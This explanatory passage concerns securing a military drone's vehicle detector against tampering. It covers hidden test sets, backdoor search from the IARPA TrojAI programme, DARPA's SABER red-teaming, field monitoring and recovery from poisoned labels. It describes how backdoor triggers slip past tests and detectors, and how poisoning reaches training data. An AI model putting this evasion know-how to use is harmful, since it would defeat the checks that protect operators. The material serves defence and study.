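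The invented army could combine these responses. When a position feed fails a check, the system at once stops using it for strikes, leaves the video on screen with a warning, and switches to the last trusted map and shows its age. Every hour, the crew copies the nearby minefields and friendly positions onto paper. If everything else fails, their paper map is at most an hour old. When the connection returns, they enter anything they added to it as a new report, with the time they saw it.

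## Testing for tampering and recovering from it

If the invented army's detector starts missing launchers, the fault may be in the live video, or it may have been in the model since training. The army can check for tampering before it issues a model and keep checking afterwards. It also needs a plan for what to do if it finds any.

### A test set that no supplier has seen

Before training starts, the army sets some images aside for testing only. The contractor and the people who label the training images should never see them, because someone who knows the test images can make sure a tampered model handles them correctly. Different people should label the test images. Otherwise one dishonest labeller could put the same false label in both sets, and the test would count the model's mistake as correct.

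The army should assign whole flights to the test set rather than single frames. Two frames filmed a second apart are almost identical, so a model trained on one can score well on the other by memorizing the first. A test set also becomes less reliable as engineers tune their models to it. If a model does well on the old test images but clearly worse on newly filmed ones, the army needs new test images.

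Testers should report results separately for each terrain, sensor and vehicle type. Suppose 5 per cent of the launchers in the test are under snow, and tampering cuts the detection rate for those from 60 to 20 per cent. The overall rate falls by only two points. Each group also needs enough images. With 200 snow-covered launchers, chance typically moves the score by about 3.5 points, so a fall of 10 points is probably real. With only 20, chance typically moves it by about 11 points, so the same fall could easily be due to chance.

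*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper, points out that tests in good conditions give no evidence of how a model behaves once an enemy interferes. It calls for continuous testing that includes using software to search a simulation for situations in which the system fails. It describes this software as ready to transfer to defence, but lists jamming, spoofing and the loss of sensors as areas that still need work.

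### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers show the detector 3,000 launchers and it never calls one a lorry. If p is the true rate of this error, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. The army can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 0.1 per cent in similar conditions. When testers see no errors, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit.

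The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 images come from only 30 flights, images from the same flight share light and terrain and tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the army has effectively run only 30 tests, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent. Even if the images are independent, dividing them equally among 30 combinations of terrain, sensor and vehicle leaves 100 for each, so the limit for any one combination is about 3 per cent.

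None of this applies to a backdoor whose trigger, such as the orange panel, is missing from the tests. Running three million more tests without the panel would not reveal it. If one vehicle in 10,000 carried the trigger, 3,000 random tests would have only a 26 per cent chance of including one, and an attacker can choose a much rarer trigger. Testers should still try panels, patches and unusual loads, but they can't try every possible trigger.

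### Searching a model for backdoors

From 2020 to the mid-2020s, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI that tried to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. It concentrated on finished models because buyers often can't see what data a supplier used. The programme's final report is Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

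Test teams, including one from the standards institute NIST, trained collections of clean and backdoored models. Research teams used some of these models to develop detectors, which they submitted as software packages. The testers then ran the detectors on models the researchers had never seen. The first round, in 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered object detection, language, software that learns by trial and error, and malware detection, and the last rounds included large language models.

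The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without showing the model any images. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect. In trigger inversion, software adjusts a pattern until adding it to images makes the model give a particular wrong answer. A small pattern that works on many images suggests a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew.

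People may not be able to identify the trigger from the recovered pattern. In a 2024 competition, 100 people looked at patterns that software had recovered and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. With a method called FEUD, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish, but only 17 per cent recognised a strawberry. An army could therefore learn that its detector has a backdoor without knowing which trigger its crews should look for.

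Tests also flag some clean models. A model trained on images of cows standing on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural" trojans, and an enemy can exploit them much like planted ones. If most of the invented army's launcher images show tarmac, trigger inversion might produce a patch of tarmac. The army should correct the weakness by adding images of launchers on other ground, but it shouldn't treat the alarm as proof of sabotage.

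The detectors often became too specialised in the models they were trained on. Many still worked well when the testers changed the model design but did worse when they changed training settings, such as the number of passes through the data. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of a single team, although results on models held back from the teams varied. The army should therefore first test several detectors on its own models, with known backdoors planted in them.

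Backdoors that work only some of the time may be the hardest to find. The testers scored detectors by the chance that they would rate a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In a round on models that answer questions, weaker backdoors reduced the typical score by less than 0.05. But in a round on large language models, four detectors that had scored perfectly were much less consistent on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. That is a small sample. An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an enemy. If it hides a marked launcher 30 per cent of the time, about three in a group of ten marked launchers will escape notice.

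Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models, and TrojAI didn't test models with more than about seven billion parameters. TrojAI's results are therefore more encouraging for the army's vehicle detector than for the language model that processes its intelligence reports.

### Attacking the whole system

A red team, a group that an organisation authorises to act as its enemy, can look for ways to attack a system without touching the model. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming began in the military as an exercise in critical thinking, and that AI developers have narrowed it to finding flaws in models. They want it to cover a system's whole life cycle, including how people use it.

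SABER, the battlefield AI programme that DARPA announced in March 2025, has a similarly wide scope. Researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that such results may not show how well an attack would work in war. SABER is meant to build a red team that can assess this.

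*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation by the programme's manager, identifies eight points where an enemy could attack. The enemy could stage scenes that an army will film to train its AI, interfere with the sensors or their links, break into the database, alter the model, degrade the live feed, query the model to extract information, or show it a trigger. The red team may combine physical objects, hacking and electronic warfare with attacks on the AI itself. Hacking or jamming counts only if it makes the AI fail, since the armed forces already test for its other effects.

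The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle crosses difficult terrain while the red team tries to slow it down. The vehicle carries cameras and a laser scanner, so fooling one sensor may not be enough. In the second exercise, the red team tries to make an autonomous drone fail in a reconnaissance or strike mission. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will also get different amounts of information about the systems, to show how much inside knowledge helps.

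Bastian's presentation measures the red team's effectiveness as:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled so that they can be added to P, and the three weights θ add up to one. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, so P is 0.5. If T is 0.6, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, their average is 0.5 and R is 2.

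DARPA's goal is to raise R by 40 per cent by the fourth experiment, which here means 2.8. The team could reach that by cutting T to 0.3 and C to 0.27, without slowing the vehicle any further. R may therefore rise because the attackers have become quicker and cheaper, so readers of the results will need all three figures.

DARPA doesn't appear to have published any yet. In February 2026 it awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract to develop attack methods and assess systems that could enter service within one to three years, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of planning before the first exercise. If the schedule started with that contract, the drone exercise would begin around March 2027.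 DARPA's *SABER* page calls the operational security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown".

The invented army can run a smaller exercise of its own. It might give the red team one labeller's account, a few vehicles to paint and two weeks, then record what the team changed and how long the defenders took to notice. The team should alter only an isolated copy of the training data. The team also needs a mixture of skills, because experts in breaking into networks often know little about machine learning, and machine-learning experts may not know how a state would break in. *AI Integrity* (2026) makes this point in proposing government-led exercises at AI companies. It also acknowledges uncertainty about how to test attacks on the vast text collections used for a language model's initial training, a problem the army would face with its commercial language model.

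### Monitoring a model in the field

Once crews are using the detector, their corrections are the easiest warning sign to collect. Suppose a unit reviews 500 detections a day and normally corrects 2 per cent of them, or 10. That number typically varies by about three by chance, so a day with 25 corrections is worth investigating.

Setting the alarm threshold too low would waste time on false alarms. If the army tracks ten vehicle types in each of 20 units, it has 200 figures to check each day. An alarm set at two standard deviations above normal would go off by chance about five times a day, while one set at three would go off by chance about once every four days.

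People can correct only the errors they see. If the detector misses a launcher, there is no marker to correct, so each unit should also have someone check a random sample of frames in which the software found nothing.

Engineers usually retrain a model on newer data when its accuracy falls. Blake, in *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority*, warns that if nobody validates that data, the new model may learn from weeks or months of bad examples. Blake works for a company that sells filters for such data, but the danger is real. If a low score starts retraining automatically, an enemy who can lower the score can also get poisoned images into the next model sooner, so engineers should investigate a low score before retraining.

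### Drift, a broken sensor or an attack

Investigators can narrow down the cause with a few quick comparisons. They first check the hash of the model file against the approved one. If they match, investigators run the previous version of the model on the footage that caused trouble. If the old version finds the launchers and the new one doesn't, the problem probably entered with the latest training. If both versions miss them, investigators should examine the footage and film the same launchers with another camera.

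The table gives the signs that favour each explanation.

| Sign | Data drift | Broken sensor | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Often gradually, with the season or new equipment | Often suddenly, after a knock, repair or update | Either way, perhaps just before an enemy operation |
| Who has the problem | All units in the same conditions | One camera, or one batch of cameras | One sector, or units that share a feed or a model |
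| What goes wrong | Anything whose appearance has changed | Nearly every kind of object | Mainly the objects that the enemy wants to hide |
| Supporting evidence | People can see the change in the video | A replacement camera works | Strange logins, changed labels, or errors that follow a particular mark |

Some cases of suspected tampering stay ambiguous. An enemy who repaints every launcher deliberately causes drift without touching any data. Weak jamming can look like a fault caused by a loose cable, and a unit that misunderstands the labelling rules can produce the same errors as a saboteur. Slow poisoning may look like the effect of a change of season, particularly if the attacker waits for one. An intruder who erases the access logs removes the best evidence of an attack.

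The army doesn't have to know whether the cause was tampering or an honest mistake before it acts. If only the new model misses launchers, returning to the old one is sensible in either case.

### Recovering from one compromised unit

Suppose investigators find that an intruder has controlled the computer of the 7th of the 20 units and changed some of its image labels, but nobody knows yet how many.

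The army first preserves the evidence by copying the model, the data set version, the access logs and the contents of the unit's computer to separate storage. A technician who wipes the computer to get the unit working again may destroy the only record of when the intruder arrived.

At the same time, it restricts the model. Crews stop relying on the model to rule out launchers but keep using it to find other vehicles, with a person checking the video. The contractor and the allies who hold copies of the images or the model should get a first warning the same day, with details to follow, because an ally may be about to train on the same labels.

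The army then goes back to the last version of the detector trained before the earliest possible date of the intrusion, which may be several versions back. That version won't have been trained on the enemy's newest vehicles, so it needs a quick test on recent footage before crews rely on it. Drones that are out of contact will keep the bad version until they reconnect, so the army needs a list of them.

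Next, the army traces the suspect data through its provenance records. If the units contributed equally, the 7th unit supplied 50,000 of the million images. Without those records, every image would be suspect. The table is based on someone spending ten seconds on each image.

| | With provenance records | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Images set aside | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Images left for training at once | 950,000 | None |
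| Time to review the suspect images | 139 hours | 2,778 hours |
| Ten people working eight hours a day | Under two days | About 35 days |

A reliable date for the intrusion reduces the work further. If the unit supplied its images evenly over two years and the intruder arrived three months ago, 6,250 are suspect. But the intruder may also have relabelled the unit's older images, so the army can limit its check to those 6,250 only if it can compare the older ones with an earlier signed version. It must also check any corrections that the unit's accounts made to other units' images.

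The army should quarantine the 7th unit's suspect images rather than delete them, because that unit may be the only one that films in snow. People from another unit can relabel the rarest images first. Relabelling won't reveal a slight change to the pixels, so they should also compare each image with the original drone recording, if one exists outside the 7th unit's computer.

Engineers then retrain the detector on the 950,000 remaining images, along with any that have passed the review. They should start from a model that predates the intrusion, because further training of the tampered model could leave its hidden behaviour in place. If the army used federated learning, removing images isn't enough, because each round of training builds on the last. If training ran for 100 rounds and the intruder was present from the 60th, the army has to return to the model it saved after round 59 and repeat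 the last 41 rounds with the other 19 units. It can do this only if the server kept a copy of the model from each round.

Testers run the new detector through all the original tests, plus tests for the effect the intruder seems to have wanted. If the false labels concerned launchers with a certain load on the roof, the testers need images of that load.

Finally, the army sends its allies the full details: the affected versions, the hashes and reference numbers of the suspect images, and the errors to look for. The reference numbers are necessary because an ally may have cropped or converted an image, which changes its hash. Some officers will want to wait until the investigation is over, since an early warning may embarrass the army or alert the intruder. A short message that names only the affected versions reduces both risks.

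### Retraining or repairing the model

Retraining takes time, so engineers may try to repair the tampered model instead. They can train it further on clean images, remove parts that seem to serve only the backdoor, or train a new model to copy its normal answers. A method called Selective Amnesia trains the model briefly on random labels until it loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its proper task, then uses clean data to restore that ability. Reese and colleagues found this and one other method promising when they weighed the reduction in successful attacks against any loss of ordinary accuracy.

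They nevertheless conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is an unsolved problem. Repair can make an attack less likely to succeed, but the defender can't be certain that the backdoor is entirely gone. For example, a repaired detector may ignore an orange panel at close range but still respond to one in poor light.

Other results from 2025 suggest caution. Corrective examples weakened the backdoors in the 250-document study, but the researchers knew which behaviour they were correcting. Rounding a language model's parameters can bring back knowledge that engineers had tried to remove, so the invented army should test a repaired detector in the compressed form its drones will carry.

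Retraining is more dependable because the new model never learns from the data the army removed. It fails if the army removed the wrong images or if the backdoor came from the commercial starting model. Retraining may still work if a few poisoned examples remain, since the gibberish backdoor in the 250-document study failed with only 100 poisoned documents, but nobody has established a similar threshold for drone images.

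No public study appears to have compared full retraining with repair on a military detector. For a model of that size, with good records and 950,000 trusted images, the army should retrain, and use the earlier version in the meantime. The army can't retrain a large commercial language model, because it has neither the original data nor the computing power, but it can ask the supplier for a clean version or change suppliers. Until it has a replacement, it can use a repaired model for work that a person checks, such as summarising reports, and keep it away from anything that leads directly to a strike.
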